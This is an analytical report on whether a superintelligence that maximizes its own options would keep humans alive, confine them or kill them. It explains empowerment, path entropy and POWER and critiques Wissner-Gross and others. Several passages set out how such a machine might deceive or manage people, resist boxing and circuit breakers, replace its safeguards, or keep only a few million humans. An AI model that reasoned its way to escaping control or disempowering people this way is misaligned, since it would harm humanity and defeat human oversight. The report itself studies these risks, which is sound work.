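# Would a superintelligence that maximizes options preserve humans or disempower them?

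## What it means for a machine to maximize its options

An option-maximizing agent's final goal is to have many reachable futures, rather than to bring about a particular one. While a chess program aims at checkmate, an option-maximizing machine would steer toward situations from which many different things could still happen, and away from dead ends. Physicists, roboticists and animal behaviour researchers have written versions of this goal as equations and used them to drive simulated particles, robots and creatures. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) offered the principle as a first step toward a physical account of intelligence.

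If intelligence is, or tends toward, a drive to maximize options, then it matters how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would treat humans if it had that drive. It might preserve them, because humans make many things possible and destroying or confining them would close off futures. Wissner-Gross has claimed that a freedom-seeking machine would not be destructive. But it might also disempower them, because humans control matter, energy and decisions that the machine could control instead. Both arguments sound plausible when stated informally. Choosing between them requires defining exactly how the machine counts futures and what "preserving humans" means.

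### Alive, in control, or neither

Humans are preserved if they stay alive, and disempowered if they lose influence over what happens, whether or not they survive. People in a comfortable, well-guarded reserve are both preserved and disempowered. The three possible outcomes are that humans live and run their own affairs, live while a machine decides, or die.

Writers on AI risk already distinguish disempowering humans from killing them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists humans losing power as one possible catastrophe and a machine exterminating or enslaving them to remove a threat as another. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an explicitly speculative forecast that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone.

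People arguing about option-maximizers can easily confuse keeping humans alive with leaving them in charge. Suppose someone shows that killing humans would reduce the number of futures open to the machine, say because living people do things that no machine could recreate. The machine would then have a reason not to kill people, but it could still confine them, since they would go on doing such things in confinement. To show that humans would stay in charge, one has to show that human *control* adds to the machine's options, which is much harder.

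Formal theory does not settle the question either. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about when keeping options open is advantageous. They conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but wrote that nobody yet formally understood if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### Agents, states, actions and horizons

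*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that registers observations through sensors, selects an action by a rule called its policy, and carries the action out. An action is a move open to the agent at a given moment. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the measure uses. "Sensor" here means the part of the world's state that an agent's option count includes.

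The horizon is how far ahead the agent looks when it counts futures. Some measures fix it as a number of steps or seconds. Others use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. An agent with a factor close to 1 is far-sighted. With a factor of 0.99, a reward three steps away counts 97 percent as much as the same reward now, while with a factor of 0.5 it counts only an eighth as much.

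### Three ways to count futures

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to the later states it senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give it this form:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A \mid r), \qquad I(S;A \mid r) = H(S \mid r) - H(S \mid A, r)$$

Here $r$ is the present state of the world, $A$ is the agent's action or a sequence of $n$ actions fixed in advance, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over those sequences. $S$ is the sensor reading after the last action. $I$ is mutual information, which the right-hand equation writes in terms of entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty: $H(X) = -\sum p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of each value $x$. $H(S \mid r)$ is the uncertainty about the later reading before one knows what the agent did, and $H(S \mid A, r)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one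 knows. The difference is the variety that the actions produce. The "max" selects the distribution $p(a)$ that gives the most mutual information, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, not what it does. If every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach.

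Causal path entropy measures how many different future histories are open to a system within its horizon. Wissner-Gross and Freer define it as

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int_{x(t)} \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \,\ln \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0))\, \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

$X$ is the system's present state, which fixes the starting point $x(0)$ of every path, and $\tau$ is the time horizon. Each $x(t)$ is one path from now until $\tau$, and $\Pr(x(t) \mid x(0))$ is the probability of that path given the start, allowing for everything the surroundings might do. The integral sign and $\mathcal{D}x(t)$ together mean a sum over all paths, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ only sets the units. Path entropy is large when very many paths are about equally likely. To make the measure predict behaviour, the two researchers add a force that pushes the system in whatever direction path entropy rises fastest. In a simulation, this force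 drives a particle to the middle of its box. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses the measure without the force, only to describe a model of a poverty trap, and calls the claim that intelligent agents follow such a force controversial.

POWER, in capitals, is how well an agent can expect to do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

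where $s$ is the state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $R$ is a reward function, which gives every state a number and so stands for one possible goal. $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution over goals, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent collects from $s$ if it pursues $R$ perfectly. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent had no say in where it began, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ nears 1. Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, puts the idea in everyday terms: imagine that you will have a goal but don't know yet what it is. Where should you position yourself? Money, contacts and useful knowledge are good answers for a future janitor and a future president alike.

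These formulas have no term for humans. People affect the result only through what the machine can reach, sense or use for some purpose.

A simple example shows how the measures differ. A machine has one button that rolls a die, which then never moves again. Six histories are equally likely, so the path entropy is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. Empowerment is zero because the machine has no influence on which face comes up. If six levers replace the button, each setting the die to a different face, empowerment rises to 2.58 bits. If the reward for each face is a random number between 0 and 1, POWER also rises, from 0.50, the expected reward of a random roll, to 0.86, the expected highest reward among the six faces. Path entropy stays at 2.58 bits if a lever is chosen at random.

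Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) stress the same contrast in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. Empowerment measures the variety that an agent can produce on purpose, not the variety that noise produces. They also show that empowerment is closely related to a variant of causal entropic forcing, since a single formula yields both, depending on the settings for how long the agent acts, waits and watches. The contrast matters a great deal for the question about humans, because an unpredictable person resembles the die. Such a person adds to the machine's path entropy just by being unpredictable, but adds to its empowerment only to the extent that the machine can steer what the person does.

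Each measure has known weaknesses. *Comment* (2013), a reply to Wissner-Gross and Freer, argues that in discrete time, with noise that is the same in every state, causal path entropy does not depend on the starting state, so the force is zero. If so, the measure favours some states over others only where the noise varies between states. Turner and colleagues object that $n$-step empowerment needs an arbitrary choice of $n$ and considers only the final reading, so it misses control over what happens along the way, though they grant that counting whole trajectories could fix this. POWER depends heavily on which goals are averaged over. For example, if those goals place all the reward on a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER.

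### A world of nine cells

An agent on a 3 by 3 grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and it senses only its own position. In one step it can reach 3 cells from a corner, counting the corner itself, 4 from the middle of an edge, and 5 from the centre. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of these counts. The table also gives the number of distinct four-step paths, and POWER for an agent whose possible goals give each cell a random reward between 0 and 1.

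| | Corner | Edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells within reach, 1 step | 3 (1.58 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
| Cells within reach, 2 steps | 6 (2.58 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| Cells within reach, 4 steps | 9 (3.17 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| Distinct 4-step paths | 157 (7.29 bits) | 221 (7.79 bits) | 313 (8.29 bits) |
| POWER, discount factor near 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
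| POWER, discount factor near 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent that looks one or two steps ahead heads for the centre. At four steps it has no preference, because it can reach all nine cells from any of them. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a maze of a hundred cells. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 reachable cells to about 46. With a hundred steps, empowerment is the same in every cell. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since a being that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

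POWER also becomes more even across cells as the agent becomes more far-sighted. A very short-sighted agent gets the best of the 3, 4 or 5 cells within one step, while a very far-sighted one can walk to the best of all nine and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one sure step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. On this grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, that is at most 0.01 between neighbours. Harris reports that far-sighted agents find POWER concentrated in a few central cells of a maze. This is consistent with the bound because Harris's result is about how cells rank for one agent, and cells can rank clearly even when their POWER differs very little.

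With path counts, by contrast, the centre keeps its lead over the corner. If all four-step paths are equally likely, the lead is almost exactly one bit, and it stays at about one bit however far ahead the agent looks. So where an agent stands can matter to one agent and not to another, even if both have the same horizon and are fairly described as "maximizing their options".

The flattening depends on the agent being able to go back. If one corner becomes a trap that the agent can enter but never leave, it can still reach all nine cells in four steps from any of the other eight. From the trap it can reach only one, which is 0 bits, however long the horizon. Christov-Moore and colleagues illustrate this with a glass jar, whose lid anyone can put back on but whose breaking nobody can easily undo. A far-sighted option-maximizer may be nearly indifferent to reversible actions, which can include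 confining people, and still care a great deal about irreversible ones, such as killing them.

The choice of sensor matters as much as the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe an open grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses only its own position, every cell scores the same, with or without the box. If it also senses the box, while the world and its abilities stay the same, cells near the box score higher, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places.

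### Options as a means and options as an end

Instrumental convergence is the idea that staying alive, gathering resources and keeping options open usually help an agent, whatever its final goal. Tarsney traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and Turner and colleagues prove a version of it for idealized agents in certain environments. All of that work treats options as a means to other goals, but this report is about an agent that seeks them for their own sake.

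Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, describe an agent that maximizes its options. It has no task other than to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as it can, and it seeks food and survival only because a starved agent has no paths left. In a simulated house of four rooms, it fetched food and then roamed through all of them, while a food-maximizing agent mostly stayed beside one food source. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats this principle and empowerment as ways of seeking variety under some constraint. They still lead to different behavior, because an agent can seek to have options without seeking to use them. In a small world with two food sources, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) finds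 that empowerment agents tend to settle at one source, where they have more control.

Even in a tiny world, an agent that values options as a means can act differently from one that values them as an end. Turner and colleagues construct a fork where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. A pure POWER-maximizer goes north, but north-east is the better move for two thirds of randomly chosen goals, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour.

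The gap widens over time. Harris suggests that a machine built to make paperclips would first accumulate POWER and then use it up, ending with almost none once everything is paperclips. An option-maximizer never reaches the second stage. Humans benefit because the machine never uses up the planet for some further purpose, but they also face a danger, since without such a purpose nothing determines how much POWER is enough.

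Today's leading AI systems are not built as pure option-maximizers. As Tarsney describes language agents, a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model works out a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, argues in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that training could still instil a desire for power for its own sake, because it repeatedly rewards power-seeking during ordinary tasks. A commenter replied that this looks no different from the familiar drive to seek power as a means to other goals. While a machine is still gathering resources, the commenter may well be right that nobody could tell the two apart from its behaviour. The difference would show once the task is finished, when the machine either gives up the power it gathered or keeps it.

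## Wissner-Gross's claim that a freedom-seeking machine would not be destructive

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross has argued that a machine seeking freedom of action would have good reasons to treat humans well. His argument draws on the physics paper *Causal Entropic Forces*, which he wrote with the mathematician Cameron Freer, and on a later, much shorter essay about thinking machines. The paper presents equations and simulations of discs, but it does not model humans. Because the essay discusses humans without using equations, readers have to work out for themselves how much of the paper applies to the essay's claims.

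### A push toward open futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer write the force that they derive from causal path entropy as

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X=X_0}$$

The gradient $\nabla_X$ gives the direction in which path entropy $S_c$, counted up to the horizon $\tau$, rises fastest from the present state $X_0$. The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. For the mechanical systems in the paper, the force is an average over possible first jolts, giving more weight to jolts that open up a greater diversity of long-run paths. That diversity includes the motion of every part of the system, even parts that the force never acts on directly. The force vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if neither the system nor its surroundings contain any randomness.

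In the cart-and-pole simulation, the force acts only on the cart, and the pole starts hanging down. The cart swings the pole up and keeps it balanced, because from the top the pole can reach any other angle with little energy. Spinning the pole continuously would also cover every angle, but always in the same direction, which narrows the range of reachable angular momenta. The behaviour appears only if the force is strong compared with the energy needed to lift the pole, and if the horizon is longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a half circle.

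The tool-use puzzle copies tests that biologists give to chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal. One small disc rests inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another small disc lies outside. Under the force, the large disc knocks the loose small disc into the tube, which pushes the other one out. The large disc can then bat the released disc around. The force frees the trapped disc because a disc that can roll anywhere adds more possible histories than one stuck in a tube. That reason applies to a marble as much as to a person, so the release doesn't show that a machine driven by this force would care about people.

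### Why two discs cooperated

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs represent two animals, each in its own compartment with a light "handle" disc. A string joins the two handles and winds around a horizontal bar, which holds a target disc that neither animal can reach. Each animal disc is under its own causal entropic force, and cooperation is not written into the program.

While the target is out of reach, neither animal disc has access to futures in which one of them hits it. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that synchronized pulling gives a much larger downward force than one-sided pulling, which means a disc that pushes its handle alone does little to bring the target closer. The two discs also start at unequal positions, and unless they coordinate when they begin to push, the string moves out of reach of one of them. The most varied futures therefore follow a joint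 push, and the force on each disc favours first moves that lead to them. The discs line up, push down together and bring the target into their compartments, where both can hit it.

Cooperation helped the discs because of how the two researchers built the puzzle. Neither disc could complete the task alone, and the compartments kept each disc from shoving its partner aside, penning it in or taking over its handle. The target also gave both discs new histories at once. A disc big enough to press both handles would not have needed a partner, and a target that fitted into only one compartment would have made the two discs rivals. The discs were also evenly matched, whereas a superintelligence and humanity would not be.

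In a 2013 io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross says that cooperation should emerge if it gains more future possibilities than competition does, and that the outcome depends on the details of the system. The first claim is true almost by definition for an agent whose only goal is to keep its future options open. The paper describes agents under such forces as "competing to consume future histories", much as organisms compete for material resources.

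### Objections to the physics

In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross calls this work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". If that were right, any sufficiently intelligent machine would have the drive to maximize its options, whatever its builders intended.

Hilbert Kappen's *Comment* objects that the force is zero if the noise is the same in every state. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step, and equal noise adds equal uncertainty wherever the system starts. Walls that absorbed the particle would change this, but the walls in the simulations are elastic, and Kappen treats a path that bounces as a mirror image of one that went straight on. He allows that the tool-use and cooperation results might survive if the calculation covers only some of the moving parts, but this is hard to reconcile with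 the statement in Wissner-Gross's paper that it covers them all. He sees no such exception for the particle in a box or the pole.

A slightly different measure avoids the problem. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, sample random paths from an agent's position and score each path by how widely its points spread around their average. Paths near an obstacle are more compact, so open space scores higher. Empowerment also favours the centre of a small grid at short horizons, without using path entropy. So a rule that rewards room to move can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but the programmer has to choose how to measure room, which makes it hard to present the rule as a law of nature.

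Other critics were less technical. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, mostly complains that he had published the main relations a decade earlier, though he also calls the claim about diverse futures "only partially true". The science writer Philip Ball (2013), writing about the simulations, observed that nothing makes the discs follow such a force and that the researchers simply imposed it. The researchers do suggest that natural selection might favour systems that behave this way.

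Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper as respectable what-if physics, but found the promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, over the top. The video credits the software with earning money on the stock market, and Ball wondered whether it had only done well in a simple simulation. The narration, which Wissner-Gross also played in a 2013 talk, does describe the stock as simulated.

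A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* raised an objection that matters more for humans, which is that one can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them as hand, tool and food. The same objection applies to "cooperation". The word suggests goodwill, or at least a bargain, but the two discs pushed at the same moment because each gained by it, and neither gave anything up for the other.

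### Control without destruction

In the same talk, transcribed on Amara, Wissner-Gross says that "the urge to take control of all possible futures" comes before intelligence, which may emerge from this "control-grabbing". This reverses the usual story of a robot uprising, in which machines first become intelligent and then try to take over the world.

The later Edge essay, *Engines Of Freedom*, is gentler than the talk, claiming that freedom-seeking machines "should have great empathy for humans" and that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent". The two can be reconciled, because a machine could take control of everything and destroy very little. Humans would then be alive but disempowered, so each of the essay's arguments needs checking against both destruction and disempowerment.

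### Destruction is hard to reverse

Wissner-Gross argues that destructive acts tend to be difficult to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. This is partly right, because an agent that commits an irreversible act loses the choice of whether to do it.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the argument holds. Suppose that while humans are free, a machine has three ordinary moves at every step and one special move, which is either to kill them or to confine them. Killing them is irreversible, but confining them gives the machine a new special move, which is to release them. The table gives the number of possible three-step histories when humans start out free and when the machine has already made the special move.

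| Special move | Ordinary moves afterwards | Histories with humans free | Histories after the special move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 3 | 54 | 27 |
| Killing | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Killing | 5 | 76 | 125 |
| Confining | 3 | 64 | 64 |
| Confining | 4 | 75 | 113 |

Killing people is irreversible, so here it removes one of the machine's moves at each step, the move of killing them later. If killing them gains the machine nothing, it halves the machine's histories, and Wissner-Gross is right. If their absence gives the machine one extra move per step, say because it can use their land or because nobody can switch it off, the gain and loss cancel exactly. With two extra moves, the machine kills them. Confinement is reversible, so the machine loses no moves by it. A machine that gains nothing by confining people is indifferent, and one that gains a single move confines them. The order of the two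 columns in each row is the same however many steps the machine looks ahead.

So irreversibility protects human lives only if losing humans would close more futures for the machine than their presence does. It does not protect their liberty. Doubt about what humans are worth to it would not help them much either, because an unsure machine could keep people somewhere safe while it found out. Some argue that the machine would lose a great deal, because living beings hold solutions it could not easily find again, but that is a separate claim about what life contains.

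The agent that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe tries to survive because dying would end its own paths. A human's death would not end the paths of a machine that keeps moving, so the agent's reason for avoiding its own death does not extend to preventing human deaths.

Breaking a rigid object such as a vase into loose pieces can raise causal path entropy, as knocking the disc out of the tube did, because the measure includes the motion of every part. An intact vase could still become shards later, but that possibility adds little to its path entropy, because the measure weights histories by their probability and ordinary jostling seldom breaks a vase. A machine that used path entropy literally might therefore smash a vase that a machine counting its available moves would keep.

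### Empathy for as long as it helps

Wissner-Gross also expects such machines to understand human feelings, which he calls empathy, because this would help them reach goals that require collaboration with people. But understanding people's feelings helps just as much with persuading, deceiving and managing them, and his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to use it for collaboration instead.

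The machine would also have this reason to collaborate with humans only while it needed them. A young superintelligence might depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machinery. Once robots could do that work as well, it would be like a disc that can press both handles. On this argument, humans could expect good treatment only until then, and the machine would have reason to shorten that period, since depending on anyone limits its freedom of action.

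A second paper, *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019), describes a simulation of 800 option-maximizing agents on a plane. Each agent samples random walks from where it stands and moves toward places where its own walks have more room. Agents have nothing to offer one another, so a neighbour is only an obstacle. When the walks end, on average, less than one agent's width from where they began, the agents keep as far apart as they can. When that distance is 5.6 widths, they line up in long chains, and at about ten widths the chains join into roughly hexagonal cells. Each agent stands in line because the line leaves it more open space on either side, although an observer might take the pattern for a social order.

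Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, get real cohesion, but by maximizing the path entropy of the *whole group*. In their simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further paths and the other to only one, and no agent knows which is which. Mann and Garnett look for the pattern of choices that makes the group's path entropy as high as possible, averaged over the two possible arrangements of the doors. By their formula, all eight agents take the same door about 17 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if each tossed a coin. Because this result depends on maximizing the group's entropy, it gives a machine that counts only its own futures no reason to stay with anyone.

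### Kindness as evidence

Wissner-Gross also argues that even the most selfish freedom-maximizer can, by treating humans well, make it more likely that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences treat it well. The machine's kindness would be evidence of how those intelligences behave, not a cause of their behavior. If minds that reason alike also behave alike, a machine that spares weaker beings has some grounds to expect that stronger beings will spare it.

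This requires that higher intelligences exist, or will exist, and can affect the machine. They must also reason enough like the machine for its behaviour to be evidence about theirs, even though they stand above it and it stands above humans. And the machine has to accept that an act can be worth doing because it is evidence of a good result, even if it doesn't cause that result. Philosophers disagree about this. Evidential decision theory accepts such reasons, and causal decision theory rejects them.

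Suppose that all of this holds, that the machine puts the chance that such beings exist at 10 percent, and that good conduct raises the chance that they would treat it well by 5 percentage points. Good conduct is then worth half a percent of what the machine could lose to them. For good conduct to be worth more than taking over, that possible loss would have to be more than 200 times what the machine could gain by taking over. A very long horizon might make the loss that large, but it would also increase the gain.

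Still, unlike the argument from irreversibility, this one implies that the machine should leave humans free, not just alive. A freedom-seeking machine would want more from its superiors than comfortable captivity, so it has reason to treat weaker beings the same way. Wissner-Gross's own comparison of the machine to supporters of animal rights is less encouraging, because even well-treated animals seldom run their own affairs.

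### Trading floors and boxes

In the interview, io9 asked Wissner-Gross how friendly such a superintelligence would be. He replied, "We don't yet have a universal answer to that," and pointed to finance, where specialized superhuman programs already do most of the trading by volume. He said that these programs compete with each other for scarce resources and, at high speeds, seem to have become somewhat apathetic to the human economy. Their success depends little on what happens on human time scales.

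The Edge essay develops the comparison by describing two economies, one faster than 500 milliseconds, where algorithms trade mainly with one another, and a slower one for everyone else. Wissner-Gross also writes that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom, and that markets tend to transfer wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. Together, these claims imply that freedom will pass from humans to machines without any attack. He calls this danger an "intelligence divide" and suggests progressive taxes on intelligence as one remedy.

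Machines and people do not really live in separate economies, where indifference might seem tolerable. Trading programs run on hardware that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off. A superintelligence acting in the physical world would draw on the same land, energy and materials as humans, and indifference would not stop it from using what they live on. Wissner-Gross attributes the separation he describes partly to the slowness of the physical world, which computers cannot yet program at high speed, and he expects that to change.

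He also draws lessons for AI regulation from finance. Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, might one day grow into a central power to cut AIs off from the outside world, and reporting rules for large traders might become a licensing system for advanced AI. Yet in the interview he predicts that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", and suggests redefining general intelligence as a process that tries to avoid being boxed. An early version of his software, set to balance on a pogo stick, found a rhythm of pushing that could "break" the simulation, which he likened to an AI escaping its confinement. If the prediction is right, the machine would resist the circuit breaker that he hopes will restrain it, and would have a reason to take control away from whoever could use the breaker.

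In the essay, Wissner-Gross also suggests a precaution that does not depend on the machine's self-interest. "For safety", he writes, people should consider building intelligent machines that maximize humanity's future freedom of action rather than their own.

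## The argument that living beings hold possibilities a machine would want

Not everyone who starts from causal entropic forces would take Wissner-Gross's advice to build machines that maximize humanity's freedom. In *Entropic boundary conditions towards safe artificial superintelligence*, Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson (2021) warn that building a superintelligence solely for human benefit would probably have unexpected and possibly catastrophic results. They also advise against giving it an explicit theory of ethics. Instead, they expect a machine that maximizes its own freedom of action to value living things for the solutions they contain. Their argument has four steps:

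1. A superintelligence will behave roughly as causal entropic forces predict, keeping as many futures open as it can.
2. Finding good solutions to hard problems takes a lot of computation, and a machine that has to repeat the work has less capacity left for other things. So maximizing freedom of action means avoiding repeated computation.
3. Living organisms embody good solutions to a great many problems.
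4. A safe superintelligence should therefore find living organisms intrinsically valuable.

The third step is the most solid, since evolution's searches took billions of years and nobody would want to repeat them. The second is weaker than it looks, because stored solutions matter only to a machine that counts the futures it knows how to bring about. Suppose a machine faces a locked safe and doesn't know the combination. A slip of paper with the combination on it would save a lot of work, but it would not raise the machine's empowerment. Dialling the right numbers was already one of the machine's possible action sequences, so the open safe already counted as a state it could reach. The slip would not raise the machine's POWER either, because POWER is calculated for an agent that pursues every goal perfectly. A real machine might well count only the futures it knows how to bring about, but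 this is an extra assumption.

The fourth step also goes too far. If organisms are valuable because they hold solutions, a machine could copy the solutions and discard the organisms, as it could with a reference book. The argument also does not single out humans. By this standard, a rainforest may be worth more than a city, and humans are driving other species to extinction. A machine trying to protect the world's stock of solutions could therefore have good reason to take land and decisions away from people.

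### Safeguards that the machine would replace

Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson add boundary conditions that make the machine what they call an "empirically bounded" agent. Its limits reflect what it can measure in the part of the universe it can access. The laws of physics constrain its actions, and so does its history as a descendant of *Homo sapiens*, in ideas and culture if not in genes. It has two top-level goals, neither of which explicitly includes keeping anyone alive: to build predictive explanations of events that are as sophisticated and general as possible, and to choose histories that bring the most sustained gain of information over the long term.

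The two researchers say these safeguards will probably remain as such machines grow more sophisticated, but then concede that a superintelligence will almost certainly replace the safeguards. They still think a machine that starts from these conditions is more likely to end up safe than one that starts from explicit ethics. That could be true if organisms remained useful to the machine, because it might then write similar limits for itself. Nothing else in the design would protect people if organisms stopped being useful to it.

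The goal of sustained information gain resembles a proposal that Elon Musk made when he launched xAI. Musk argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that a maximally curious AI would probably be the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". But a curious AI would lose interest in humans once it had nothing more to learn from them, while an AI that maximizes options could still find them useful. The blogger Scott Alexander predicts, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations until it had learned the general principles, and then move on. Curiosity also doesn't require treating the subjects well, and Alexander points out that fruit flies seldom fare well when scientists study them. It is also unclear whether humans would be what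 interested a curious superintelligence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that they would be, but in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he said that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in each other.

### Many values in one mind

In a newer argument, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a plurality of values keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world. Animals have many partly independent drives that keep each other in check, rather than one score that adds everything up. An animal approaching food may override its fear until a twig cracks, when fear takes over and it runs. Heylighen concludes that a superintelligence would not eliminate this pluralism, because the superintelligence itself needs it.

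But all these values are inside a single mind, so the argument for having them doesn't support having many people around. Heylighen writes that language models already have a rudimentary version of this pluralism, which they picked up from human texts. A machine that has read those texts could keep the pluralism even if the people who wrote them were gone.

Heylighen makes a separate claim about humans. A mind needs new data to learn more about the world, and collecting good data takes physical interaction guided by experience, hypotheses and values. He writes that this is "best done through the collective activity of humans", supported by AI, robots and instruments, and that no independent AI system could do it alone, whatever its computing power. If he is right, a superintelligence would need people. But his reasons show only that a mind needs bodies, instruments and something to care about.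 They do not show that the bodies must be human, and a superintelligence could have robots and laboratories.

He also dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate humanity, arguing that today's systems serve their users' goals and have no drive of their own. He makes an exception for AIs selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, which might compete with humans for electricity. An option-maximizing machine has a drive of its own, so his argument does not apply to it.

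Heylighen would probably object that an option-maximizing machine could not work, because judging everything by one goal means examining too many futures. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences. Yet chess programs beat every human player without examining them all. An option-maximizer could also work from a sample of possible futures, as the simulated agents of Hornischer and colleagues do.

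### Records and simulations

On these arguments, living beings are safe only if the machine cannot get the same possibilities without them. It probably can for solutions that evolution has already found. A human genome has about three billion letters, which can be stored in less than a gigabyte. The genomes of all eight billion people would take up about six billion gigabytes, and far less after compression, because they are nearly identical. Frozen cells could preserve much of what the sequence leaves out, and people have already written down a great deal of what they have learned.

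Ideas that people have not yet had are harder to store. Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that no model can fully replace humans as a source of knowledge. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. In an example Dekan borrows from the physicist Michael Berry, predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside it, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. Dekan adds that rare events often matter a great deal in complex systems, and that a rough model would miss them.

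This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could foresee what actual people will do, but it may not need to. A simulated atmosphere soon stops matching the real weather but still produces storms. Similarly, a simulated society that drifted away from the real one could still produce inventions, which would be no less useful for being different. Unpredictability alone is also a poor reason to keep anything, since the motion of colliding billiard balls is unpredictable too.

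A commenter on Dekan's post accepted that the machine would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but expected it to have no use for them afterwards. Dekan replied that it would still want to observe real people. The commenter noted that if humans survived only in simulations, they would be disempowered, and most people would have died. Simulated people might be conscious, but they would live entirely inside the machine's computers.

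### How many people would be enough

If simulations fall short and the machine wants living people, it still does not need everyone. Suppose that one person in a million has some talent that might prove useful. The chance that a random group of $N$ people includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N$$

If one person in a million has a certain talent, a random group of 10,000 people has a 1 percent chance of including someone with it. The chance is 63 percent for a group of one million and 99.3 percent for five million. Five million is less than a thousandth of the people now alive, and the machine could keep fewer if it chose them carefully. It would need to keep billions of people only if the talent were as rare as one in a billion.

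Being useful would not guarantee these people good lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare them to farm animals in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Keeping hens is humanity's most efficient way of making eggs, so there are plenty of hens, but many live in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also breed animals for output and decide which cattle may mate. A machine that valued people for their inventiveness could treat them similarly.

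### Artificial minds as a source of variety

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that even if a superintelligence benefits from diverse perspectives, humans are not the best source of them. The machine could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than people do and use much less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that AI minds could vary more, since all human brains share one basic anatomy and one evolutionary history. The essay *Another Kind Of Diversity*, published by Edge, recommends placing some AIs on the Moon or in deep ocean trenches, where they could educate themselves without human contact and form concepts suited to those places.

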